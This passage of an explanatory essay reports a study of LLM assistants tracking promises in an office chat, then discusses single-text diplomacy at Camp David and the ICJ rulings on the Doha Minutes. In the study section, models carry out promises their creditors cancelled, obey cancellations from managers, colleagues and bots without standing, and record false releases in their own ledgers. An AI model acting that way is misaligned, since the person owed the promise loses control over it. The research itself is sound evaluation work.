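| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 → 0 | 28 → 1 | 50 → 81 |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with public weights, carried out the promise in 69 per cent of episodes in which the creditor had directly cancelled it. In the transcripts, the model accepts the cancellation but seems to lose track of it, much as other agents lose track of a term, and books the room a few turns later when the agenda becomes final. Its overall rate of wrongful execution stayed between 62 and 78 per cent across different wordings and repeated runs.

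The larger models kept track of cancellations but accepted them from the wrong people. Without a policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83 per cent of episodes after a colleague cancelled it directly and in all of them after the manager did. Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89 and 97 per cent, respectively. The table shows only 28 per cent for gpt-6.1-sol because that average also covers episodes with hints or messages from bots, in which the model nearly always checked with the creditor.

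Llama doesn't fit either pattern. It dropped the promise in 64 per cent of episodes in which nobody had cancelled anything, so its high rate of wrongful release is mostly forgetting. Part of the forgetting measured here is an artefact of the test. In one kind of promise, the assistant was supposed to post an announcement, but the request left out the text. Some models asked for the text, never received it and so never posted. This accounts for every uncancelled promise that gpt-6.1-sol dropped. Without those episodes, gpt-6.1-sol was fully correct 90 per cent of the time with the policy.

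Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at keeping track of a promise but no better at judging who may release it. The comparison between the two Qwen models is weak evidence for this, because they also differ in version and in the software that ran them, and the larger one was compressed. A more convincing test compared the same models with and without reasoning before they replied. Reasoning cut Qwen3.5-9B's wrongful execution without the policy from 67 to 33 per cent, but raised its wrongful release from 9 to 23 per cent, after subtracting promises it would have dropped anyway. For Gemma, wrongful execution fell from 53 to 9 per cent and wrongful release rose from 11 to 46 per cent.

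The written policy greatly reduced wrongful release in the larger models, which began to ask the creditor instead of obeying. It helped little with models that lost track of the cancellation. In gpt-6-luna, it more than doubled wrongful execution, perhaps because a paragraph about protecting requests led the model to keep promises that the creditor had cancelled.

### Hints, reports and "go ahead after all"

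Rank mattered more when a message was ambiguous. Without a policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise after 86 per cent of hints from the manager, such as a remark that the team probably wouldn't need a room, but after only 22 per cent of hints from a colleague. It checked with the creditor in 89 per cent of episodes when a colleague reported that the creditor had cancelled, but never when the manager reported it.

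Across all six models, a speaker with standing had about six times the odds of getting a promise dropped as a speaker without it, other things being equal. Outranking the creditor multiplied the odds by 1.6, and being a person instead of a bot multiplied them by 2.6. The models therefore respond to standing, but also to rank and to whether the speaker is a person, which should make no difference.

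Without a policy, Llama, Gemma, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-6-luna checked second-hand reports with the creditor in at most 10 per cent of the episodes that contained them. With the policy, the rate for the six models ranged from 49 to 100 per cent. Since half the reports were false, an assistant that believed them all would be wrong half the time.

The models had more trouble with factual claims. If someone truthfully reported that the action was impossible, the assistant had to check, drop the promise and tell the creditor why. No model did all this in more than 22 per cent of episodes, even with the policy. The test of false claims was partly unfair to the stronger models. After finding that a claim was wrong, gpt-6.1-sol often asked the person who had made it, or the manager, whether the claim still held. Only the creditor could reply in the test, so the model got no answer and held off. In a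 real office, the person it asked would probably have replied.

Most models also obeyed a colleague who said "go ahead after all" after the creditor had cancelled. In episodes without a policy, they did so 67 to 100 per cent of the time, except for gpt-6.1-sol, which did so 8 per cent of the time. Qwen3.5-9B often carries out cancelled promises even without such a message, but after the colleague's message it acted at once in 83 per cent of episodes, before the condition held, which suggests that it took the message as a new order.

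With the policy, Qwen3.8-27B obeyed such messages in 11 per cent of episodes, but Gemma still obeyed in 94 per cent. The policy covers cancelling a request but doesn't mention reviving one, so a model has to infer that the same restriction applies.

Models often follow the later of two conflicting instructions when they come in separate messages, but usually follow the first when both are in the same message. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave models conflicting instructions and changed only how they were delivered. The first instruction won 72 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model, when both were in one message, and 23 to 63 per cent of the time when they were in separate messages. The pattern of the last speaker winning may therefore not hold when a summary puts Alice's cancellation and Bob's reply side by side.

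### What the agent needs to know

To find out what caused each error, Wei and colleagues gave the models missing information directly, without the policy. They call these conditions oracles because the information came from the researchers' own record of the episode, which a real assistant wouldn't have. One version added a sentence saying that only the person who received a promise (the creditor), or someone they name (a delegate), can release it. Another displayed the promise, the creditor and any delegate after every message. A fuller version also showed whether someone entitled to release the promise had done so.

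Stating the rule reduced wrongful release from 64 to 37 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B and from 28 to 7 per cent in gpt-6.1-sol. Displaying the creditor reduced it further, to 10 and 0 per cent respectively, and reduced it from 58 to 19 per cent in gpt-6-luna. Wrongful execution followed a different pattern.

| Wrongful execution | Nothing added | Rule | Creditor | Creditor and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
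| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 72% | 63% | 24% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 46% | 74% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 31% | 47% | 58% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 33% | 37% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 6% | 9% | 0% |

Only providing the promise's current status substantially reduced wrongful execution, and it did so in every model that often made this error except Llama. If a model has lost track of a cancellation, telling it that Alice was entitled to cancel helps little, because the missing information is that she did cancel.

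In three of these models, displaying the creditor without the status made results clearly worse. But that display still began with "Open commitment" after the creditor had cancelled, so it showed an outdated status rather than none. This false label, rather than knowing who the creditor was, may have caused the worse results. Either way, a record of who is owed what can mislead an agent if nobody updates it.

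In another version, whenever someone without standing spoke, the model was told that the speaker couldn't release the promise and to check with the creditor. This made models ask about second-hand reports far more often, in 40 to 100 per cent of episodes, but wrongful execution was still about as high as when the display showed only the creditor.

### A ledger that the agent keeps

A deployed assistant has to work out a promise's status from the conversation, so Wei and colleagues gave five of the models tools for keeping their own ledger. Each model could add a promise and the person it was owed to, and later mark it as open, released, done or on hold, noting who caused the change. The software displayed the ledger after every new message. The researchers told the models to record every change but did not explain who could release a promise. They left out gpt-6.1-sol because it never carried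 out released promises in the main test.

The ledger nearly eliminated wrongful execution in most models. Without the policy, the rate fell from 67 to 6 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B, from 53 to 4 in Gemma and from 21 to 0 in gpt-6-luna. Llama recorded 97 per cent of valid releases but still carried out 24 per cent of the released promises, so a correct entry didn't reliably stop the model from acting on a released promise.

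The models also recorded releases by people who had no right to grant them, and then followed those entries. With the ledger, Gemma's wrongful release rate rose from 11 to 55 per cent and Qwen3.5-9B's from 9 to 67 per cent, again after subtracting promises the models would have dropped anyway. Adding the policy reduced the false entries, as the table shows.

| Model | False releases recorded, ledger alone | False releases recorded, ledger and policy | Fully correct, policy alone | Fully correct, ledger alone | Fully correct, both |
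|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 46% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77% | 1% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 84% | 14% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 68% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 42% | 0% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

All five models did best with both the policy and the ledger, but only gpt-6-luna's improvement over the policy alone is clearly larger than chance would explain. It had the most to gain from adding the ledger, because the policy had made it carry out more released promises and the ledger corrected that.

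Wei and colleagues report that a ledger with the policy matches or beats the best oracle display. The comparison favours the ledger, because the models with oracle displays didn't have the policy. Still, it shows that an agent can do well with its own notes and one paragraph of rules.

The assistant's ledger had fields for both the creditor and the person who caused a change. Ordinary software could compare the two and reject an entry that released Alice's room because Bob said to, unless Alice had named Bob as someone who could release it. In the experiment, the model had to make that judgement itself.

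### From one assistant to four negotiators

The office chat is simpler than the microscope negotiation. It has one assistant, scripted colleagues and a creditor who is always available and tells the truth, and each promise is owed to one person. In the negotiation, West owes its 10 per cent to North, South and East together, but the formula for standing allows for only one creditor. If North's agent tells West not to bother paying, North has at most given up its own claim, and West's agent still needs to hear from South and East.

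Negotiating agents also act for somebody else. When East's agent writes that the groups can drop T4, the other agents have to decide whether East has authorised it to give up that protection or only to answer questions about individual loans. They may disagree about whether the message releases North, and then their records differ again even though every agent has applied the creditor rule.

Finally, the colleagues in the test had nothing to gain from cancelling a promise, but West's agent would save its group money by reporting that the others had agreed to waive its share. A negotiating agent that believed such reports as readily as most of these models did would make it easy for other parties to escape their obligations.

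## How do diplomats keep many parties working on one text?

When four negotiators each keep their own record, the records can differ, and the negotiators may then disagree about who was entitled to change what. Diplomats avoid some of this trouble by having everyone work on one draft. The best-known method is the single-text procedure, which Harvard law professor Roger Fisher made famous. Simmons (2022), in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits Fisher with creating it, but in their 1981 book *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and William Ury thank their colleague Louis Sohn for introducing them to the idea. Sohn served in the American delegation to the United Nations conference on the law of the sea, where about 160 states had worked from single texts since 1975.

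### Criticism first, acceptance last

The procedure needs a drafter, preferably somebody with no stake in the outcome. Suppose the four groups in the microscope negotiation hire a mediator.

1. The mediator asks each group what it needs and why, without asking for concessions. East explains that it wants a say over outside loans because its samples stay inside the microscope overnight.
2. The mediator writes a rough draft of the whole agreement and tells the groups that nobody has to accept it.
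3. The mediator asks each group what is wrong with the draft. North objects that a paying customer won't wait weeks for East to reply.
4. The mediator revises the draft so that East has three days to answer and time to remove its samples. The groups criticise the new version, and the mediator revises it again.
5. When the mediator can't improve the draft any further, each group answers yes or no to the whole text.

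Most people would rather criticise than concede. *Overview of the One-Text Procedure* recommends asking the parties how and why a draft is unacceptable, since the drafter can learn from their complaints what the parties need. In the strict version that *Try the One Text Procedure when negotiating* (2012) describes, the parties can't edit the draft themselves, so nobody has their own wording to defend.

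The usual alternative to a single text is for each party to write its own draft and send it to the others. Each party then writes down the most it hopes for, and must strike out its own words in public whenever it makes a concession. A single text also gives each party only one draft to read, while n separate drafts create n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is 6 for four groups and 12,720 for 160 states.

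### Camp David, September 1978

On 5 September 1978 the American president, Jimmy Carter, brought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Sadat presented an Egyptian draft on 6 September. The next morning Begin went through it with Carter and disputed dozens of points, according to the *Draft Summary of Meetings*, a day-by-day American record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian with extracts from diaries and memoirs. Begin wanted to ask Sadat to withdraw the draft, but Carter persuaded him to call it unacceptable instead. The leaders' joint meetings went so badly that Carter kept the two men apart from then on.

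The Americans then wrote their own drafts. Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, did most of the early work on a general framework for peace, which covered the West Bank and Gaza. Carter wrote the first draft of a separate agreement on Sinai, the Egyptian peninsula that Israel had occupied since 1967. It took him about half an hour, and Sadat asked for only two changes. There were two documents because Begin refused to put Sinai and the Palestinian territories in the same one, according to *Camp David Negotiations* (Eilts, Lewis and colleagues, 1994), a panel discussion among American officials.

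The Americans took each version of the framework to one delegation and then the other, collected objections and wrote the next version. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance kept a master copy of the 10 September draft that recorded which Israeli changes the Americans had accepted or rejected. William Quandt, a member of the White House staff, recalled some twenty versions, while Fisher and Ury put the number at about twenty-three.

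From 13 September Carter worked on the wording directly with one person from each side, Begin's legal adviser Aharon Barak and the Egyptian diplomat Osama el-Baz. *Getting to Yes* describes a simpler process, in which the Americans draft and the parties criticise. Samuel Lewis, then the American ambassador to Israel, said on the panel that collecting comments separately was an excellent technique but hadn't resolved the basic disagreement over whether Israel would ever leave the territories. Working with Barak also helped because he could persuade Begin to accept wording that Begin would have refused from Carter or Sadat.

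Sadat nearly went home on 15 September. He told Vance that if he and Carter signed a text and Begin didn't, his concessions would become the starting point for the next negotiation. Fisher's procedure reduces this risk by waiting until the end to ask every party to accept the text.

### One clause in nine days

The drafters had particular trouble with a clause on the Palestinians' part in deciding their own future. Carter had first used its wording in a statement at Aswan, Egypt, that January. Saunders's 9 September version, in *A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David*, used the same wording, as did the next day's draft, which is available from ibiblio under the same title (1978).

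| Date | Wording under discussion | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | The Palestinians "participate in the determination of their own future", and the people concerned consent to the peace treaty | |
| 10 September | The same, without the consent to the treaty | Israel wants to add "through talks", and Egypt refuses |
| 14 September | A series of stages, including a popular vote and a choice of government | Begin says it leads to a Palestinian state |
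| 15 September | New Israeli wording that includes the word "also" | Each side can read "also" differently |
| 16 September | A numbered list of the ways in which the Palestinians take part | Israel says the list gives their role too much prominence |
| 17 September | The Palestinians take part through negotiations, a vote by their elected representatives and a decision on how to govern themselves | Both leaders sign |

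The 14 September version caused the sharpest quarrel. Vance had tried to give Israel what it wanted from the phrase "through talks" without using the words that Egypt had refused. Begin rejected this version at a meeting with Vance, and Stein and Zack (2018) publish the Israeli notes of that meeting in *Memorandum of Israeli Delegation Consultation with US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance*.

Begin attacked the popular vote. Barak thought the vote was a side issue, because the voters could only ratify a treaty that Israel could already veto. He objected that the draft made Palestinian participation the purpose of the negotiations and left no room for Israel to claim sovereignty. Barak's objection was more useful to a drafter than Begin's because it identified what had to change.

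The signed text, *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* (United Nations, 1978), gives each party something. Elected representatives vote instead of the whole population. The Palestinians take part "through" several steps, starting with negotiation, so Israel got back most of the two words it had lost.

Historians can't trace every change to the person who proposed it, because few notes of the drafting survive. For the summit meetings that Carter attended, the Office of the Historian found only one record made at the time, Lewis's handwritten notes from the last day. The Americans preserved successive versions of the text much better than the reasons for the changes.

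### Brackets and provisional agreement

At the same meeting on 14 September, Begin complained that the Americans had gone back on a formula they had agreed with Israel. Vance denied that there had been full agreement. Begin had taken the American acceptance as final, but Barak settled the point by recalling that the Americans had said they would accept the formula if the Egyptians did.

Diplomats have conventions to prevent this. They put square brackets around any wording that not everyone has accepted. In the microscope agreement, "South has the microscope on [Tuesdays] [Wednesdays]" would mean the groups agree on one day a week but not on which day. Brackets around all of T4, the term on lending, would mean at least one group doesn't want the term at all.

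Brackets around disputed wording make the remaining disagreements easy to find. But if every party can add its own bracketed wording, the text becomes a collection of rival drafts. At Camp David, Moshe Dayan, Israel's foreign minister, asked Carter for a paper setting out the differences side by side, paragraph by paragraph. A drafter following Fisher's method would instead choose one wording and ask the parties what was wrong with it.

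Even a clause without brackets is usually provisional. Negotiators often follow the rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", because they trade concessions across clauses. South may accept 30 per cent of the costs only because it gets Tuesdays. If the groups later give Tuesdays to North, South is free to reopen the cost split. Each party's acceptance of a clause is therefore a commitment conditional on everyone accepting the whole text.

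The rule lets any party hold up a nearly finished agreement by reopening a clause that the others thought settled, or by refusing the last clause until it gets something extra. Chairs therefore treat a clause without brackets as closed in practice, and expect a party that wants to reopen it to give a reason.

### A text for 160 states

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in 1973 and had to write rules for fishing, shipping, seabed mining and much else. At its 1974 session in Caracas, one committee produced a paper that listed the main alternatives on each of its subjects. The paper fairly recorded what states wanted, but nobody could negotiate from so many variants. In 1975 the conference had the chair of each of its three main committees write a single text on that committee's subjects.

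| Year | Text |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Informal Single Negotiating Text, in separate parts by the committee chairs |
| 1976 | Revised Single Negotiating Text |
| 1977 | Informal Composite Negotiating Text, which combined the parts |
| 1979–80 | Revisions of the composite text |
| 1981 | Draft Convention |
| 1982 | Convention on the Law of the Sea |

"Informal" meant that the text committed nobody, so a state could negotiate on a paragraph for years without having accepted it. A minority's objections still counted because the delegates had agreed not to vote on substance until they had exhausted every effort to reach consensus.

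The chairs had a great deal of power because they wrote the text, and a state that disliked a paragraph had to persuade others to change it. In 1977 Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, changed a compromise that delegates had worked out in a group led by Jens Evensen of Norway. Elliot Richardson, the head of the American delegation, publicly rejected the new provisions. The next year the conference stopped the chairs from revising the composite text on their own initiative. A change now had to come out of the negotiations, or have widespread and substantial support in the full conference and improve the chances of consensus.

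At Camp David the drafter also had its own interests, and the main protection was each party's right to refuse the final text. That protection is weaker than it sounds, because a party can be pressured to accept. Before the talks ended, Carter took Sadat through everything he would lose if they failed. Vance's master copy and the conference's 1978 rule help earlier, because they let parties challenge a change before pressure to accept the draft builds.

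The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea adopted its convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, mainly because of its rules on seabed mining. A year later it announced that it would still follow the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea. The other states had offered those rules as part of a package, on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". That principle can't stop a state from following only the parts it likes once an agreed text exists.

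### The summit that had no text

In July 2000 President Bill Clinton brought the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and Israel's prime minister Ehud Barak to Camp David, and the talks failed. In *Lost in the Woods*, Aaron David Miller (2020), who was on the American team, blames the failure partly on the lack of a negotiating text that the Americans controlled. Whenever the team met an obstacle, it changed direction. On the fourth day it gave Ehud Barak a paper and he forced the Americans to amend it, which in Miller's view effectively ended the summit.

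Miller also criticises the Americans for showing everything to Israel first, but that can't be the whole difference, because Carter's team did much the same. The Israelis received the first American draft on 10 September 1978, and the next day Sadat received a version revised after their comments. Egyptian officials complained that this version retreated from earlier American positions. But Vance had refused some of the Israeli changes and told the Israelis which ones. The drafter's ability to say no to each party probably matters more than the order in which the parties read the draft.

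Miller doesn't think a better procedure would have saved the 2000 Camp David summit. In 1978, Sadat and Begin were strong leaders in a hurry, and an agreement on Sinai was within reach. Barak and Arafat were politically weak and had to deal with Jerusalem, borders and refugees. *Why Camp David II Failed* (2012) likewise argues that Clinton's proposal was outside the range both sides could accept. In December 2000 Clinton gave both sides a set of terms, and Arafat still didn't accept them. But this was not much of a test of Fisher's method, because Clinton presented the terms without rounds of criticism and revision.

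The success of 1978 has other explanations too. Sadat gave Carter a private list of possible concessions on the second day, so the drafter knew early how far Egypt might go. Carter kept the press away, applied heavy pressure and talked Sadat out of leaving. *Roger Fisher* (2013), a tribute in the *Harvard Law Review*, says Fisher's advice helped bring about the accords, and it may have. But the two summits differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much the single text contributed. The text probably helped the two governments find an agreement both could accept, but more drafts won't help if no such agreement exists.

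### Words that each side reads differently

A drafter can also get a sentence accepted by choosing words that each side reads in its own way. Barak's "also", which remained in the signed text, is an example. Lewis wrote in *Handwritten Note Prepared by the Ambassador to Israel* on 15 September that Barak took the word to leave room for other claims to the territories, including Israel's. The Egyptians could read it as adding Palestinian self-determination.

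On the last day, Barak accepted a sentence that based "the negotiations" on Resolution 242, in which the UN Security Council had called for Israel to withdraw from occupied territory and for peace within secure borders. Lewis noted that Barak took "the negotiations" to mean only the talks on a peace treaty, while Vance took it to include the talks on the territories' final status. Barak and Vance each asked for his reading to go on the record.

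The Camp David drafters dealt with one disputed phrase by moving it to an annex. The drafts of 9 and 10 September quoted UN Resolution 242 on "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". Begin objected at length, and the main text of the signed framework omits the phrase. According to the Institute for Palestine Studies, the full resolution was attached to the framework, so Egypt could still point to the words.

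The usual safeguard is to write down each side's interpretation. Barak accepted that the Palestinians "shall govern themselves" but, Lewis noted, wanted the minutes to add Israel's reading, "through their autonomous institutions". Ten letters accompanied the accords. In one, reproduced by the American Presidency Project (1978), Sadat insisted that all Israeli settlers leave Sinai, a question that Begin had left to Israel's parliament. Even if such minutes and letters are not legally binding, they prevent a party from claiming later that it had never heard the other reading.

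Diplomats keep the parties working on one text without ending their disagreement. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Consulate General in Jerusalem to the Department of State* records that after the Camp David summit, Begin disputed a set of American replies about the accords point by point. One of the phrases at issue was the Palestinians' "legitimate rights".

The two Camp David texts suggest that vague wording does most harm when somebody has to act on it. The Sinai text gives distances, troop limits and dates. Israeli forces had to withdraw behind a named line between three and nine months after the treaty. Egypt and Israel signed that treaty in March 1979, and Israel completed its withdrawal in 1982. The Palestinian text left the main questions open, and the parties never fully carried it out.

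Vagueness was only one reason. Saunders told the panel that he had failed to persuade Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the West Bank Palestinians that the accords offered them anything. Daniel Kurtzer, another diplomat on the panel, said that the three governments that negotiated the accords had cared more about Sinai. Begin or Sadat might not have signed if the Palestinian clause had been clearer.

Long drafting sessions create misunderstandings. The Americans and Israelis worked on the first draft from 9.30 pm until 3 am. On 13 September, Carter, Barak and el-Baz worked from soon after 8 am until after 10 pm. Carter and Begin's lasting dispute over a freeze on Israeli settlements arose from another late meeting, on the night before the summit ended.

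Parties can ask for time to review a draft. On 11 September, the Egyptians requested twelve hours for Sadat to consult his advisers, although Carter took the request as a bad sign. A drafter can also restate the position aloud in front of a witness. On 15 September, Carter went over the remaining terms with Sadat in the presence of Vice President Walter Mondale to make sure that all three understood them the same way.

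### Language models as drafters

An AI drafter doesn't get tired the way Carter did, and it can interview every party at once. The best-known early experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to choose which statements the group saw. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system wrote new versions in response.

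Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The machine followed Fisher's sequence of drafting, criticism and revision, but with only one round of criticism. The statements expressed opinions and did not oblige anyone to pay a share of a cost, so participants had less reason to fight over a word such as "also".

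In January 2026, Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested an AI intermediary with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain. Each person's bonus depended on how good the agreement was for them. In half of the experiment, the first agreement was final. In the other half, the language model GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and in confidence, and proposed a new agreement that replaced the first only if both accepted it.

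This order gives people a reason to be candid. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide their deadline while the price is open, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once the price can't change without the buyer's consent, the buyer can safely mention the deadline. In Fisher's procedure, the parties must reveal their interests before anything is settled, so they depend much more on the drafter's discretion.

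Both sides accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposal left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and added terms such as payment dates and the transfer of the domain. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements had contained any terms besides the price. People who received a proposal rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who did not.

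The model mostly filled gaps in very thin contracts and left the contested price alone, which makes the high acceptance rate less impressive. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the interview itself, since the other pairs were not interviewed. Participants found the new agreements no clearer or easier to carry out than the old ones.

Older software had much less success at improving finished deals. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, 163 pairs had reached agreements that could have been better for both sides, but only 21 pairs improved them. Those systems required the parties to reopen talks with each other, whereas the language model wrote the new proposal itself and the parties only had to accept or reject it.

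So the domain experiment included the interviews, the draft and the final yes or no, but left out the rounds of criticism in between. It also had only two parties and one proposal. Neither experiment had an AI drafter revise binding terms for several parties over many rounds. In that setting, a human drafter's own preferences, and mistakes carried over from earlier drafts, are most likely to affect the result.

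## When do the minutes of a meeting bind those who signed them?

Diplomats often end a round of talks by signing agreed minutes instead of a treaty. Agreed minutes are a record of the meeting that the participants adopt as correct. Usually the host, a mediator or one delegation drafts them, the others propose changes, and the heads of the delegations sign or initial the result. Agreed minutes are supposed to settle which offers the participants accepted, whereas a reader of a transcript has to work that out from everything that anyone said.

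Agreed minutes also differ from a note that one side writes for itself, though both may be called minutes. *Minutes of departure conversation between President Carter and PM Begin* (Dinitz, 2014) is Menachem Begin's account of a private talk at the White House on 20 September 1978, three days after the Camp David summit. Begin dictated it to Simcha Dinitz, Israel's ambassador in Washington, who had not been in the room.

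Distinguishing minutes from a treaty is harder, because the minutes ministers sign may only record their disagreements or may contain promises. The leading case on this distinction is a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain.

### The Doha Minutes

Qatar and Bahrain both claimed the Hawar islands in the Persian Gulf, and they also disputed some shoals and their sea boundary. The king of Saudi Arabia had mediated since 1976. In December 1987 both states accepted his proposal to refer "all the disputed matters" to the International Court of Justice, which can hear a case between states only if they have consented. A committee of the three countries tried through 1988 to draft a joint request to the Court. It failed, partly because Qatar would not let the Court decide who had sovereignty over Zubarah, a place on Qatar's coast that Bahrain claimed.

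To get round this, Bahrain had proposed that the two states ask the Court to decide "any matter of territorial right or other title or interest" between them, without naming any of the places. Qatar accepted this "Bahraini formula" two years later, at a summit of Gulf states in Doha. On 25 December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed a short document headed "Minutes". It reaffirmed the earlier agreements and extended the Saudi mediation until May 1991. After that, "the two parties" could take the matter to the Court under the formula.

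The mediation failed, and in July 1991 Qatar went to the Court alone. Bahrain objected that the Minutes were only a record of negotiations, like the minutes of the 1988 committee.

The International Court of Justice rejected this argument by 15 votes to 1 in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). The judges looked at the content of the Minutes rather than the heading, because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains most of the rules on treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its name. The ministers had listed commitments that their governments accepted, some of which took effect at once, rather than simply describing their discussions and summarising where they agreed and disagreed. The Minutes were therefore an international agreement. A year later, the Court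 added that the committee's minutes from the same negotiation had no binding force.

Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to commit his country to a legally binding agreement. Under Bahrain's constitution, a treaty about its territory took effect only once it had become law, so he could not have signed one with immediate effect. He had been willing to sign only a political understanding. The judges did not think they needed to consider what either minister had intended. A minister who has signed a text that records commitments can't later say he meant it as something else.

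This rule is sensible because the other side can read the text but can't know what the minister privately intended. If private reservations counted, no signature could be relied on. But the rule is harsh on people who sign in a hurry. Shigeru Oda, the only judge to vote against, later wrote that the ministers had signed "without the slightest idea that they were signing a tripartite treaty". Ministers who want to avoid that result can add a sentence saying that the minutes create no legal obligations.

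Bahrain also argued that Qatar seemed not to have considered the Minutes a treaty either, because it had waited six months before registering them with the United Nations. The judges answered that late registration doesn't affect whether an agreement is valid. They also followed a rule, stated by the Court's predecessor in 1927, that judges disregard offers and admissions a party made in negotiations that ended without an agreement. A negotiator can therefore suggest a concession without being bound by it if the talks fail.

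### A communiqué that did not bind

The Court had reached the opposite result in 1978, in a case about the Aegean seabed. The prime ministers of Greece and Turkey had met in Brussels in May 1975 and issued a joint press communiqué stating that they had decided the International Court should resolve the question of the Aegean continental shelf. Greece took the case to the Court on its own in 1976.

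The Court did not reject the communiqué for being unsigned and uninitialled. It said that no rule prevents a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement, and that judges must consider above all its actual terms and the circumstances in which the parties wrote it. Before the meeting, Turkey had been willing to consider only a joint submission. The judges found nothing in the communiqué to suggest that Turkey had changed its position, so it did not commit Turkey unconditionally to letting Greece bring the case alone.

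Like Turkey, Bahrain had worked for a joint submission and denied ever agreeing to anything else. The Court's ruling that the Doha Minutes were binding established only that Bahrain had some obligation. The Court still had to decide whether Qatar could bring the case alone.

### "Either of the two parties"

In its 1994 judgment, the Court put off that question. Qatar's application left out Zubarah, so the Court gave the two states until 30 November to submit the whole dispute, "jointly or separately". Their representatives met three times in London and again failed to agree, largely over whether the words "sovereignty over Zubarah" should appear in the main text. Qatar then filed a document by itself. Bahrain replied that "separately" meant two acts, one by each state. The Court's order therefore had the same ambiguity as the phrase "the two parties", which the judges still had to interpret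 as meaning both states or either one.

The International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1995) describes how the wording of the Doha Minutes changed. Oman's draft allowed "either of the two parties" to submit the matter after May 1991. Bahrain asked for the Arabic word *al-tarafan* instead, and Qatar accepted it. Qatar translates the word as "the parties" and Bahrain as "the two parties", but both admitted that translation could not settle whether one party could submit the matter alone. Arabic has a special form for pairs, which shows that there are two parties but not whether they have to act together. The same ambiguity arises in English. Few people would read a school rule that "the two parents may collect the child" as requiring both to turn up, but it is less clear that one signature is enough under a bank rule that "the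 two account holders may close the account".

The Court decided by 10 votes to 5 that Qatar could bring the case alone. The majority relied mainly on the rest of the sentence. The word "may" suggested an option, and "once that period has elapsed" suggested that a state could use it as soon as May 1991 had passed. A joint request would first have required more of the negotiations that had already failed. The two states could also always have gone to the Court together, so a clause allowing only that would have added nothing.

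Bahrain also argued from the wording of its formula, which began "The Parties request the Court to decide". The majority accepted that Bahrain had written those words for a joint request. But the ministers had since moved the formula into the Minutes, where, in the majority's view, it only defined the subject of the dispute.

Bahrain's best evidence was its own amendment, which removed "either of" from Oman's wording. It would have had little reason to insist on this change if it was content for either state to act. Qatar explained that the change clarified that both states had the right to apply. Stephen Schwebel, the Court's vice-president, wrote in his dissent, "One has only to read this argument to reject it." Oman's wording had already clearly given each state that right. Nicolas Valticos, the judge Bahrain had appointed, added that ministers at a summit preoccupied with Iraq's invasion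 of Kuwait would hardly have spent time replacing a phrase with another that meant the same.

The majority answered that the ministers had dropped Oman's wording without replacing it with a requirement to act together. It could not see why dropping words that suited Qatar should mean adopting Bahrain's reading.

Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen compared the clause with an older agreement between Britain and Iceland on fishing disputes. Britain had proposed that the Court could hear a dispute "at the request of either party", so that one country could apply alone. Iceland preferred "the several parties", but Britain insisted until Iceland gave way, so both governments clearly thought the wording mattered. Shahabuddeen also rejected the argument that Bahrain's reading made the clause useless. Sometimes a treaty records a compromise that the parties attempted but did not reach, and a court should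 not make it more effective than they did. Schwebel found a use for the clause in any case, since it kept both states out of court until the mediation had ended.

The dissenters are convincing about what Bahrain wanted, but they don't establish that Qatar agreed to it. Qatar may have accepted *al-tarafan* because it could still read the word its own way. If the two governments never agreed on a meaning, the result depends on how a court resolves the doubt. The majority chose the reading that made the clause most useful. Schwebel and Shahabuddeen would have refused to hear the case, because the Court has no power over a state that has not consented. Their rule seems better when consent itself is in dispute.

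All three ministers had signed the same Arabic text and no one ever disputed its wording, so perfect copies would not have resolved the disagreement over its meaning. Agreed minutes keep the parties from losing a term or recording it differently, but the parties may still have meant different things by it.

### What drafts can prove

The Court treated Bahrain's amendment as secondary evidence because of how treaty law ranks its sources. Neither state had joined the Vienna Convention, but the Court applies its rules on interpretation as customary law, which binds states generally. Under Article 31, an interpreter first reads the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context includes other agreements the parties made in connection with the treaty. The interpreter also considers what the parties later agreed the treaty means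 and how they carried it out.

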